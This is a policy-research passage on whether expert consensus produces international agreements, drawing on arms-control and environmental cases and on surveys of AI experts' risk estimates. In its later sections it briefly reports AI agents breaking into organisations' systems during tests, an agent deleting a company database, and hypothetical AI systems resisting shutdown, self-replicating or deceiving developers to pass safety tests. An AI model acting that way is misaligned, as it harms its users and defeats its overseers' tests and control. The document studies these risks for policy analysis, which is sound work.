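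McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI's expert networks are closer to commercial interests than were the nuclear scientists, who worked on government programmes. Large sums of money may distort what some AI experts say about safety. An outsider may also doubt that people whose employers sell the technology would pass Haas's test and withdraw if the evidence contradicted them. A foreign government may therefore give their consensus less weight, even if it is sincere.

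Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison doesn't have to fit closely to be useful, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, widens the range of proposals people take seriously, and is instructive even when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. This is a fair defence of the comparison as a source of ideas. But this defence lets no mismatch count against the comparison, which therefore offers little help in predicting whether an AI agreement will succeed.

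### The five cases rated

These ratings are again judgements based on the histories. Governments and experts often disagreed about weapons, so the first table has a column showing whether the main negotiating governments shared the experts' beliefs.

| Case | How large? | What causes it? | What harm, and for whom? | What would reduce it? | Did governments share these beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
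| Baruch Plan, 1946 | High | High | High | Moderate | On the danger, but not on the remedy |
| Test ban, 1963 | Low | High | Moderate | High for fallout, low for detecting underground tests | Largely |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Partly in Washington, unclear in Moscow |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Moderate | Moderate | High | Low | In public only |
| Modified organisms, 2000 | Low | Low | Low | Low | No |

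| Case | Conclusion | Participation | Depth | Compliance | Effect on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | None | None | Very high as proposed | None to measure | None |
| Test ban | Treaty | Wide, without France and China | Moderate | High | Large on fallout, small on the arms race |
| Missile defence | Treaty | Both states that mattered, until 2002 | Moderate, or low if neither would have built a shield | Mostly high, with one serious breach | Disputed |
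| Biological weapons | Treaty | Nearly universal | Low for the United States, very high for the Soviet Union | A massive breach | Uncertain |
| Modified organisms | Treaty | Wide, without the main exporters | Low | Uneven | Uncertain |

Experts agreed most about the hazard in the case of the Baruch Plan, the only case that produced no treaty, and agreed least in one of the cases that produced one. But the plan also asked for far more than any of the treaties, so it may have failed as much because of its demands as because expert consensus had little influence. A more modest agreement in 1946 might have succeeded, though it probably would not have stopped the arms race.

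The outcomes fit better with how much each government had to trust its rivals. In 1963 each side could detect a forbidden nuclear test from abroad. Satellites could photograph the large radars that a missile shield needs. American officials thought they could tolerate cheating on germ weapons. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an importing country makes its own decision. Only the Baruch Plan required the United States to give up its most powerful weapon, and the Soviet Union to give up its chance of getting one, while relying on untested controls.

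## Does consensus produce agreements, or do interests shape both?

In the regime databases, agreements tend to do better on well-understood problems. This pattern could appear for at least four reasons even if shared beliefs had no effect on what states do.

States endorse science that suits their interests. Governments have a reason to accept the evidence for a treaty if they would gain from it, and to call for more research if they would bear most of the cost. Britain called the evidence on both North Sea pollution and acid rain inconclusive, according to Andresen and colleagues. If interests drive both what governments say they believe and what they sign, a correlation between the two does not show that consensus produces agreements.

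Agreements also pay for research. The members of the ozone treaty set up three standing panels, on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, which have published assessments every four years since 1989. The treaty therefore produced some of today's consensus on ozone. Sometimes the expert assessment body comes first, as with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which began work before governments started negotiating a climate convention.

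Consensus and agreements can occur together because both are more likely when a problem is cheap to solve. Suppose states face 100 problems, half of them cheap to solve and half expensive. Experts reach consensus on 40 of the 50 cheap problems, because nobody has much reason to fund doubt, but on only 10 of the 50 expensive ones. States conclude agreements on 80 per cent of the cheap problems and 20 per cent of the expensive ones, whatever the experts think. They then have agreements on 34 of the 50 problems with consensus and 16 of the 50 without it. Consensus appears to roughly double the chance of an agreement, but within each group the chance is the same with or without consensus.

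Finally, research on regimes leaves out failures. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007), in *International Nonregimes*, complain that it has "no control groups". Scholars have looked for what successful negotiations have in common and found active networks of experts. But such networks also campaigned on coral reefs and small arms, on which states had concluded no treaty at the time of the paper, so the presence of these networks can't explain why some negotiations succeed and others fail.

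### How governments edit climate science

The most detailed evidence that interests shape consensus comes from the IPCC. Scientists write its reports, but governments negotiate each Summary for Policymakers line by line and must all accept the result. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which chaired that year's UN climate talks, claimed that there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, links the claim to the editing of the latest IPCC report. China had proposed replacing a reference to phasing out fossil fuels with weaker wording about coal and subsidies, and Saudi Arabia and India had wanted to delete the reference. The final summary on mitigation used "phase-out" only once, about facilities with high emissions. A government could then present the omission as science, even though other governments had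 negotiated it.

Hai studied the sessions that approved six reports, three from the 2013–14 assessment and three from the 2021–23 assessment, using records from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports who spoke for and against each change. For example, when India and Saudi Arabia proposed changing one sentence, New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Ireland opposed the change. Hai coded India and Saudi Arabia as against the scientists' draft and the other four countries as for it, and coded 574 statements across 86 countries in this way.

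An ideal-point model uses this record to place every country and every draft statement on the same line. It assumes that a country challenges statements far from its own position, defends those close to it, and stays silent on those in between. It then estimates the positions that best fit what the countries did. Hai set the scale by fixing Germany at 1 and Saudi Arabia at −1. Countries that often challenge the statements Germany defends end up near Saudi Arabia. Small delegations that rarely speak end up in the middle whatever they believe, so the model measures the positions governments express, not their private views.

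Hai expected two divisions among countries at the IPCC. Large emitters might want weaker science than vulnerable countries with low emissions, and old industrial powers such as the United States might quarrel with newer ones such as India over who should pay. Hai measured the second division using countries' voting records in the UN General Assembly, which indicate how far each country supports an international order led by the United States. Voting records explained 48 per cent of the variation in countries' positions at the IPCC, while total emissions explained only 13 per cent. The main conflict was therefore among large polluters, as it is in climate negotiations. According to Hai, new industrial powers want the text to stress historical emissions, while old ones want it to stress where emissions are growing.

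Hai then tested whether firmer science reduces the conflict, and found that rival powers disagreed less when the science was uncertain. The IPCC attaches a level of confidence or likelihood to almost every statement, which Hai converted to a scale from 1 (most certain) to 4 (least certain). Each pair of countries scored 100 on a statement if they took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides, and 0 if they did not interact. Each standard deviation of distance between two countries' UN voting records lowered their score by about 0.24 on the most certain statements and about 0.15 on the least certain.

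Hai argues that when the science is uncertain, large polluters can unite in emphasising the doubts, which weakens the case for any costly treaty. Once the science is firm, they can no longer do this and argue instead about who is responsible. Greater certainty therefore changes what governments disagree about, but may not reduce the disagreement. A weak consensus might even help bring more states into an agreement, but Hai warns that the agreement may be too weak to prevent the harm.

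These effects are small. The United States and Saudi Arabia took the same side on 14 statements and opposite sides on 22. For the countries furthest apart, the difference between the most and least certain science corresponds to about two statements out of 574, and the estimate is noisy. Hai also predicted that uncertainty would increase conflict between large and small emitters but found no such effect, and describes the evidence for both hypotheses as mixed. They were hard to test partly because the basic science was settled before the first of these sessions, so the statements varied little in certainty. UN votes also reflect alliances and ideology, so the 48 per cent does not measure economic interest alone.

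The study provides good evidence that governments bargain over the wording of a consensus, but it doesn't show that they can write whatever they like. Oil exporters took part in approving the 2021 summary, which called human influence on the climate unequivocal. Bargaining seems to have affected emphasis and remedies more than the central finding. A test of the claim about consensus should therefore measure expert opinion from the underlying research, because the summaries also reflect what governments would accept.

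### What advisory bodies can change

If governments can distort the science, a better advisory body might limit how much they do. Andresen and colleagues examined this by comparing the scientific bodies of six environmental regimes.

| Regime | Scientific consensus | Political conflict | What governments did with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | High | Low | Followed it |
| Climate | High | High | Acted, but did less than scientists advised |
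| Biodiversity | High | High | Mostly failed to follow it |
| Whaling | Disputed by a minority | High, over values | Ignored early warnings, then banned more than scientists advised |
| Acid rain | Grew after the first agreement | Moderate | Followed it more over time |
| North Sea | Grew after the first agreement | Moderate | Followed it more over time |

The ozone panels are the closest example of a panel's design making a difference. They are formally subordinate to the treaty's political bodies but have kept a reputation for impartiality. They also assess technology and costs, so they can tell governments which cuts are feasible as well as which are desirable. Andresen and colleagues doubt that governments could have tailored the rules so well without the panels.

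Thousands of experts from more than 130 countries have contributed to the IPCC's reports, and drafts go through two rounds of scientific review, yet emissions kept rising. Scientists agreed that biodiversity losses were severe long before governments created a permanent panel on the subject. Andresen and colleagues attribute the difference in outcomes between ozone and biodiversity partly to the panels but mainly to the sharper conflict of interests over biodiversity. They conclude that the design of an advisory body matters but is seldom decisive.

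Whaling shows that strict rules need not follow expert advice. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to ban all commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. Most members objected to killing whales, and estimates of whale numbers could not settle whether that objection was right. A researcher would be wrong to infer from the ban that scientists had agreed it was needed.

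Andresen and colleagues treat the ozone problem as benign partly because its panels reached scientific consensus. If consensus helps make a problem benign, the type of problem is not a separate explanation for success. A better comparison would rate how much states' interests conflicted without considering how well anyone understood the science. All six cases also ended in an agreement, so the comparison, like the regime databases, includes no cases where states failed to reach one.

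### Why some assessments persuade

Governments disagree about how independent an advisory body should be. Andresen and colleagues report that rich countries tend to value scientific autonomy, while many developing countries see "autonomous" science as work done by the rich for the rich. They want political control before a report is final. Governments edit IPCC summaries line by line, which lets them weaken the text but may also be why they accept it.

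Clark, Mitchell and Cash argue in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that an assessment influences people only if they see it as relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible, and legitimate, meaning that the process was fair and took account of their concerns. Even an assessment that meets all three conditions may not have influence. Each audience judges for itself, so people in Washington may find a report credible while people in Delhi find it illegitimate. One chapter of the book examines why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries.

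Their research team first expected the content of reports to explain most of the variation. Halfway through the project, they concluded instead that the process of making an assessment, including who took part and who argued with whom, mattered more than the document. The three conditions can conflict. A panel of the most eminent specialists may be highly credible, but if nearly all of them come from a few rich countries, other governments may doubt that it is fair. Adding members from more countries helps with legitimacy but may bring in people with less expertise. Bodies that assess AI science face the same trade-off. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Information as Influence* that rules on participation, framing and scope can help balance these tensions.

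Clark and colleagues present these ideas as propositions for others to test. But two chapters in their own book, on climate change and on acid rain in central and eastern Europe, largely attribute the growing influence of assessments to changes in the wider political context, not to better assessments. Tests could also be circular, because a government that dislikes an assessment's conclusions may call the process unfair. When a panel's members are appointed, researchers could avoid this by asking officials whether they trust it, before anyone knows what it will conclude.

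### When findings change interests

Governments sometimes learn from experts what their interests are. The objection that interests shape both consensus and agreements depends on governments already knowing this. West Germany changed sides on acid rain when its own forests appeared to be dying. Its industry still had to pay for cuts in sulphur emissions, but the government had changed its view of what it would lose without them.

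Coral reefs are an opposite case that also supports this reply. Dimitrov and colleagues found no organised opposition to protecting reefs. Tourism and drug companies stood to gain, and the United States, Japan, France and Australia supported international initiatives. If interests alone decided the matter, a treaty should have been easy, but states never began to negotiate one. Dimitrov and colleagues' explanation is that scientists could describe the local damage when a reef died but not the harm to other countries, so governments saw no reason to bind one another. A sceptic could answer that the harm may be mostly local, in which case governments judged their interests correctly and better science would not have produced a treaty.

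Small arms are a better case for the sceptic. In the mid-1990s, experts on the arms trade helped to put these weapons on the UN's agenda. But several governments wanted to protect their arms industries or keep supplying allies, and putting the issue on the agenda did not change what they wanted. In 2001, a UN conference adopted a non-binding programme that covered only the illicit trade. States did adopt an Arms Trade Treaty covering small arms in 2013, so a failure to reach agreement may only be a delay.

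To show that a finding changed a government's interests, a historian would need to show that the government revised its estimate of its own losses after the finding and before it changed its negotiating position, while the price of the remedy, the party in power and pressure from allies stayed roughly the same. Officials should also have cited the finding as a reason in private papers. The evidence is stronger if the finding was unwelcome, because a government has no motive to invent a belief that costs it money. Comparing the country with others where the experts were not active, as Peter Haas recommends, would strengthen the evidence further.

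### A fair test

A test of the claim across many cases would have to deal with all four sources of error at once. It could work as follows:

1. **List problems, not treaties.** Dimitrov and colleagues suggest including a problem if states could all gain by cooperating and at least one other condition favours a treaty, such as a powerful state's support. They also require at least three countries to have policies of their own on it. This excludes cases such as street litter, where nobody would expect a treaty.
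2. **Include every kind of non-agreement.** States never negotiated on coral reefs, and they negotiated on forests for years without a treaty. They drafted common rules on business competition after the Second World War, dropped them when the US Congress rejected the charter that contained them, and returned to the subject in the 1990s.
3. **Fix the date at which to measure beliefs.** This could be the five years before formal talks began. For problems that never reached formal talks, it could be the five years before an international meeting first raised them.
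4. **Code beliefs only from documents written in that period.** Coders should rate experts and governments separately, and should rate beliefs about size, causes, victims and remedies one at a time.
5. **Keep the coders blind to outcomes.** One team should rate beliefs and another should rate success.
6. **Measure the rival explanations over the same period.** These include conflicting interests, the power of the states that want action, the price of substitutes, the means of verification and any recent shock.

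Blind coding is the hardest step, because a coder who reads the word "chlorofluorocarbons" will recognise the ozone case and remember how it ended. Researchers could replace such names with neutral labels, then ask the coders to guess each outcome. If coders who guess correctly give systematically different ratings from those who don't, knowledge of the outcome has probably affected the scores.

The timing in the last step matters because consensus can change the factors that rival explanations cite. If scientific consensus on CFCs brought regulation closer, for example, it also helped make substitutes cheaper by creating a market for them. A study that controlled for the price of substitutes on the day of signing, rather than before the talks, would therefore remove part of the effect it was trying to measure.

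For cases that have not yet produced a treaty, Dimitrov and colleagues suggest statistical methods that count them as unfinished, much as a medical trial counts patients who are still alive when it ends. They also recommend combining two kinds of comparison. If expert consensus matters, it should be present in successful cases that otherwise have little in common, and it should differ between cases that are otherwise alike but have different outcomes.

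### How many cases are enough?

Even a well-designed test may have too few cases to detect a real effect. By convention, researchers call a correlation statistically significant if one at least as strong would appear less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no real relationship. The fewer the cases, the stronger the correlation has to be to qualify. The thresholds below come from Hawkes Learning's *Critical Values of the Pearson Correlation Coefficient*. Controlling for a rival explanation raises the threshold as much as losing one case.

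| Number of cases | Correlation needed with no controls | Correlation needed with five controls |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

In the regime databases, the average correlations between uncertainty and failure lie between 0.20 and 0.36. If the true correlation between consensus and success is 0.3, a study of 12 independent cases with no controls would have only about a 15 per cent chance of finding a significant result. A null result would therefore provide almost no evidence about the claim. A significant result would overstate the correlation, because it would have to be at least 0.58, nearly twice the true figure.

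With 40 cases, the chance of detecting the effect rises to a little under half. An 80 per cent chance would require about 85 independent cases, more than twice the number of regimes in the two databases combined.

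## How far do AI experts agree on hazards and mechanisms?

Researchers can question AI experts while governments are still deciding what to do, whereas historians have to reconstruct what experts believed before past negotiations. Some well-known figures disagree sharply. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, considers it effectively zero. Surveys show what less famous experts believe.

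### High averages, wide spread

In late 2025 the 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as at least 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm that is harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. The mean estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the risks if governments and organisations carried on as they were. If they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the mean estimate stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and did not fall below 5 per cent for any.

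The table shows four of the five risks the panel rated most severe. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own actions.

| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Mean chance of catastrophe under current practice | 95% confidence interval | Mean chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
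| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The confidence intervals show how precisely the study estimated the panel's mean, but they can also be used to calculate roughly how far apart the experts were. For weapons and cyberattacks, the interval extends about 6.2 points on either side of the mean, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of experts, so if all 84 answered, the standard deviation was about 3.2 × √84, or 29 points. Because no answer can be below zero, a spread that wide around a mean of 21 implies many low estimates and some very high ones. For example, the mean and spread would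 have been about the same if four-fifths of the experts had said 6 per cent and the rest 80 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Experts typically expected "substantial" harm, a level that covers up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses, but they differed sharply over the chance of a catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

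Some of this spread may come from how a catastrophe was defined. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. One panellist argued that the yearly damage from cyberattacks already exceeded the catastrophic level. Experts who agreed on the facts could therefore think a catastrophe almost certain if they counted financial damage, but unlikely if they counted deaths. The threshold for deaths also helps to explain why forecasters in tournaments with stricter definitions put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

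The panel had no consensus on which risks were most worrying. Each expert could name three, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 per cent of them.

The experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. They mostly considered users and the public highly vulnerable, and gave the main responsibility to governments and to the developers of general-purpose AI. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met the study's strict rule for consensus, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". But the survey's questions were about users, companies and industries, not countries, so it can't show whether experts expect the harm to cross borders, which Dimitrov found so important in the ozone negotiations.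 MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, does argue that one country's rules on dangerous capabilities might not protect the world if other countries had none.

The panel was also unrepresentative in ways that matter for diplomacy. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 20 per cent completed the survey. Only 17 of the 211 panellists who gave their region were in Asia, and only nine said they worked for a company at the frontier of AI development.

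### Tool or agent?

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey that found rival "tool" and "agent" views of AI. Most were researchers who had published at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, two-thirds were academics and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship.

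In the survey, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views, which are compatible because a risk can deserve attention even if other people exaggerate it.

One of the clearest differences between professions was over whether people can control AI. On a five-point scale, safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, whereas academics gave it 2.93 and industry staff 2.71. The groups differed much less on whether advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop a drive to preserve themselves, with averages of 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36 respectively. This resembles the earlier example of Anna and Ben, whose forecasts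 diverged only over whether operators could stop a misbehaving agent. The sample is tiny, though, as the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

Many respondents did not know the basic concepts of AI safety. One is "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself, since it could not achieve the goal if switched off. 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity was associated with about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their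 supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from rejecting its premises. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The survey partially tested this by having each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about powerful technologies and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result gives little reason to expect that explaining the concepts to sceptics would quickly produce consensus.

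### Twenty per cent against 0.12

A much longer attempt at persuasion took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. One group was 11 people concerned about AI, all specialists recommended by staff of the project's funder or by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The other was 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure opinion in the field.

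The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. At the start, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 per cent among concerned participants and 0.10 per cent among sceptics. By the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

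The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI systems could operate autonomously, including by resisting attempts to shut them down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the typical members of the two groups from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent. Even this question was ambiguous. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that "resisting shutdown" could mean running spare copies on several cloud services or breaking into secure private data centres, which is much harder.

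The groups' forecasts were much closer when they covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group's median forecast was a 40 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, by causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent, so most of them did not think advanced AI was safe. But they expected slower change than the concerned group did, and thought that AI systems would be less likely to develop deadly goals, that killing everyone would be harder, and that society would respond better. These differences reflected a dispute about evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to long chains of theoretical argument, whereas the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

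For both groups, one of the questions whose answer would most change their views was whether their own peers would change their minds. If many experts wait for people they trust to change their minds first, opinion could stay divided for years and then shift quickly.

A government might not need the two sides to agree. Several sceptics thought their own low estimates were worryingly high, and one argued that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. Under the decision rule used earlier, a very large loss can justify signing even if it is unlikely, provided the government believes the remedy works.

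The forecasting record does not yet show whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about a range of threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate.

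### What a standing panel adds

In 2025 the institute began surveying a panel of 339 experts about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, and found that each made up roughly half of the variation in forecasts. Suppose one expert expects an AI milestone in 2035 and another expects it in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. Each forecast has a variance of 25. The variance between their central estimates is also 25, since each is five years from the average of 2040. If both experts came to expect 2040 but kept the same standard deviation, the total variance would fall from 50 to 25.

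Most of the panel's forecasts were also far more modest than those of the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. A government may therefore hear a very different account depending on whether it consults company leaders or a wider group of experts.

In the panel's spring 2026 survey, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, defined as an AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because these dates are so close,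 timing may not be the main reason the two groups have differed over the risk of catastrophe, although medians can hide a wide spread.

Consensus about dates may also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Questions about what the panel will conclude are easy to misread. An expert who predicts that 30 per cent of colleagues will say progress has been rapid is not giving a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader found an error involving a question of this type, and the institute corrected its report.

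In the summer of 2026 AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The Delphi study and the spring survey had already ended, so neither measured whether the incidents changed expert opinion. Asking the same people the same questions again would give the best evidence. A frightening event might lower forecasts of catastrophe. Six members of the concerned group lowered theirs during the 2023 project, and three of them said this was because the release of GPT-4 had made policymakers and the public pay more attention to the danger.

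### Hazard by hazard

On **cyberattacks**, experts largely agree on both the hazard and the mechanism. Several Delphi panellists said that AI finds weaknesses, writes malicious code and tailors deceptive messages, so attackers need less skill and can reach more victims. The panellists had real attacks to learn from. They disagreed more about how well societies would cope. One compared large attacks to earthquakes, which people cannot prevent but can prepare for and rebuild after. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. A government that expects defenders to win has less reason to accept limits in negotiations.

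Experts widely agree that AI could increase the danger from **biological weapons**, but they agree only partly on how. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters judged that AI could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. AI could contribute in at least two ways. A chatbot could help a novice make a known pathogen, or a specialised biological model could help a skilled scientist design a new one. Filters on a chatbot's answers would address the first route but do little about the second. Experts also disagree about how far the practical difficulty of laboratory work still protects the public, which the International AI Safety Report called hard to assess. The Delphi study can't resolve the question because it put biological weapons in the same category as cyberattacks.

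AI experts as a whole share neither the size of the hazard nor the mechanism for **loss of control**. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the Delphi panel's mean chance of a catastrophe was about 17 per cent, or 9 per cent with pragmatic measures. The panellists' written comments show how different the beliefs behind these averages were:

- One expected AI agents by 2030 to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned agent sustain an attack on critical infrastructure.
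- Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller economic and social harms, with no single system in charge.
- Others denied that AI systems have goals of their own, and blamed any harm on the human values built into them.
- One replied that this interpreted "goals" too narrowly. A coding agent that deletes a company's database while completing a task is acting against its users' wishes, whatever is going on inside it.

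The first panellist might want limits on the autonomy of AI systems, the second might prefer ordinary product rules, and the third group might want to regulate the people who build and use the systems. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in 2025, described a similar division. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

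The hazard of **AI-automated AI research** depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which speed up research further. Dangerous abilities might then appear faster than anyone could test for them. The loop would weaken if progress depended more on scarce chips or slow experiments than on researchers' time. According to METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), researchers were learning to measure how well AI does this work but disagreed significantly about what the measurements implied. METR, which tests AI capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to find out where they differed. Some people expected full automation to transform the economy, while others doubted that the effects would be so dramatic. The Delphi study did not rate this hazard separately, but listed AI development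 as one of the dangerous capabilities, alongside deception and hacking.

On **concentration of power**, experts share much of the concern but describe several mechanisms. It was the second most common main worry among Delphi panellists. Some of them pointed out that large developers can afford more computing power, earn more from it and then use their wealth to influence governments. Saeri and colleagues mention another account, in which ordinary people lose influence as AI replaces their labour, because employers and states no longer depend on their cooperation. The category also included the unfair distribution of benefits, so two panellists could give it the same rating while one feared a dictatorship and the other feared inequality. Safeguards in an AI model would not stop either outcome. A treaty might also be difficult, because a government that expects to gain power has little reason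 to prevent its concentration.

### Statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Joint statements provide evidence of agreement across countries, which surveys with few Asian respondents cannot. In 2023 many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not say how AI might cause extinction, so people with incompatible views on that question could sign it.

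In 2024 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, published an article on extreme AI risks in the journal *Science* with a group of colleagues that included Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. That March, Chinese and Western scientists also met in Beijing and issued a more specific statement. They proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

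1. It should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.
2. It should not take actions to increase its own power unduly.
3. It should not help people to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. It should not carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.
5. It should not deceive its developers about its ability to cross the other lines.

The list covers four of the five hazards discussed above. It leaves out the concentration of power in human hands, since the second line is about AI systems that seek power for themselves. The list also includes several mechanisms, including one in the fifth line that could defeat safety tests.

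The statement shows that influential scientists in both China and the West can endorse the same list of hazards, but not how many of their colleagues would. The organisers invited people who already took the danger seriously, and those who disagreed had no reason to sign. The signatories also did not have to estimate how likely a system was to cross any of the lines.

### Do AI safety researchers form an epistemic community?

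AI safety researchers meet most of Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Many are recognised experts, and many share values influenced by effective altruism and by longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations' welfare. Online forums, career advice, research prizes and forecasting projects have helped to spread their ideas, and members now work in AI companies, universities and policy organisations. To some extent, they also share a policy aim. In the survey of 111 experts, safety researchers mostly wanted people to build artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon", while opinion in industry varied more.

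Shared tests of validity are harder to establish, partly because researchers approach AI safety in different ways. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguishes between an engineering approach and a philosophical one. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from failures in existing systems, while those who take the philosophical approach reason about much more advanced systems and accept thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems. A laboratory result that changes the first group's beliefs may not change the second's.

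Haas's other test is whether members would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. Decisive evidence about predictions for 2100 may not arrive in time. Most of the cruxes from 2023 will resolve in 2030, but both sides said the answers would change their forecasts only slightly.

AI experts do not form a single epistemic community. Besides the AI safety community, there is a network usually associated with AI ethics, which has its own evidence and remedies. It concentrates on documented harms such as discrimination and often criticises the attention given to extinction. The AI safety community is therefore one of several groups offering governments an account of the hazards, which may help explain why Kalish found that it had little lasting influence on policy. Its close social ties could also weaken its case abroad. If its members read the same forums and learn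 from the same mentors, their consensus is weaker evidence than the same consensus among people who reached it independently.

### Is a wider consensus possible?

Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI research has many ways to produce evidence and a few ways to summarise it, but no established process for forming a consensus. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best available summary of the evidence. The 2025 edition had 96 expert authors and the backing of 30 countries. The report could publicise a consensus that scientists had already reached, but Bommasani thinks that creating one would overburden a project that already takes many months.

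Bommasani wants NeurIPS to experiment with a process based on the IPCC's. IPCC authors work in groups organised by expertise and try to reach consensus through discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they may describe the competing interpretations.

Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that they need not agree on everything. The evidence supports this reply for some questions but not for others. The participants in the 2023 project were well informed and spent weeks trying to understand one another, but their forecasts hardly converged. A conference is unlikely to produce more agreement on the probability of extinction. But the Delphi panel did reach consensus on many questions about who was vulnerable and who should act. Researchers might also agree on what a particular model can do, or on whether a safeguard withstands a known attack.

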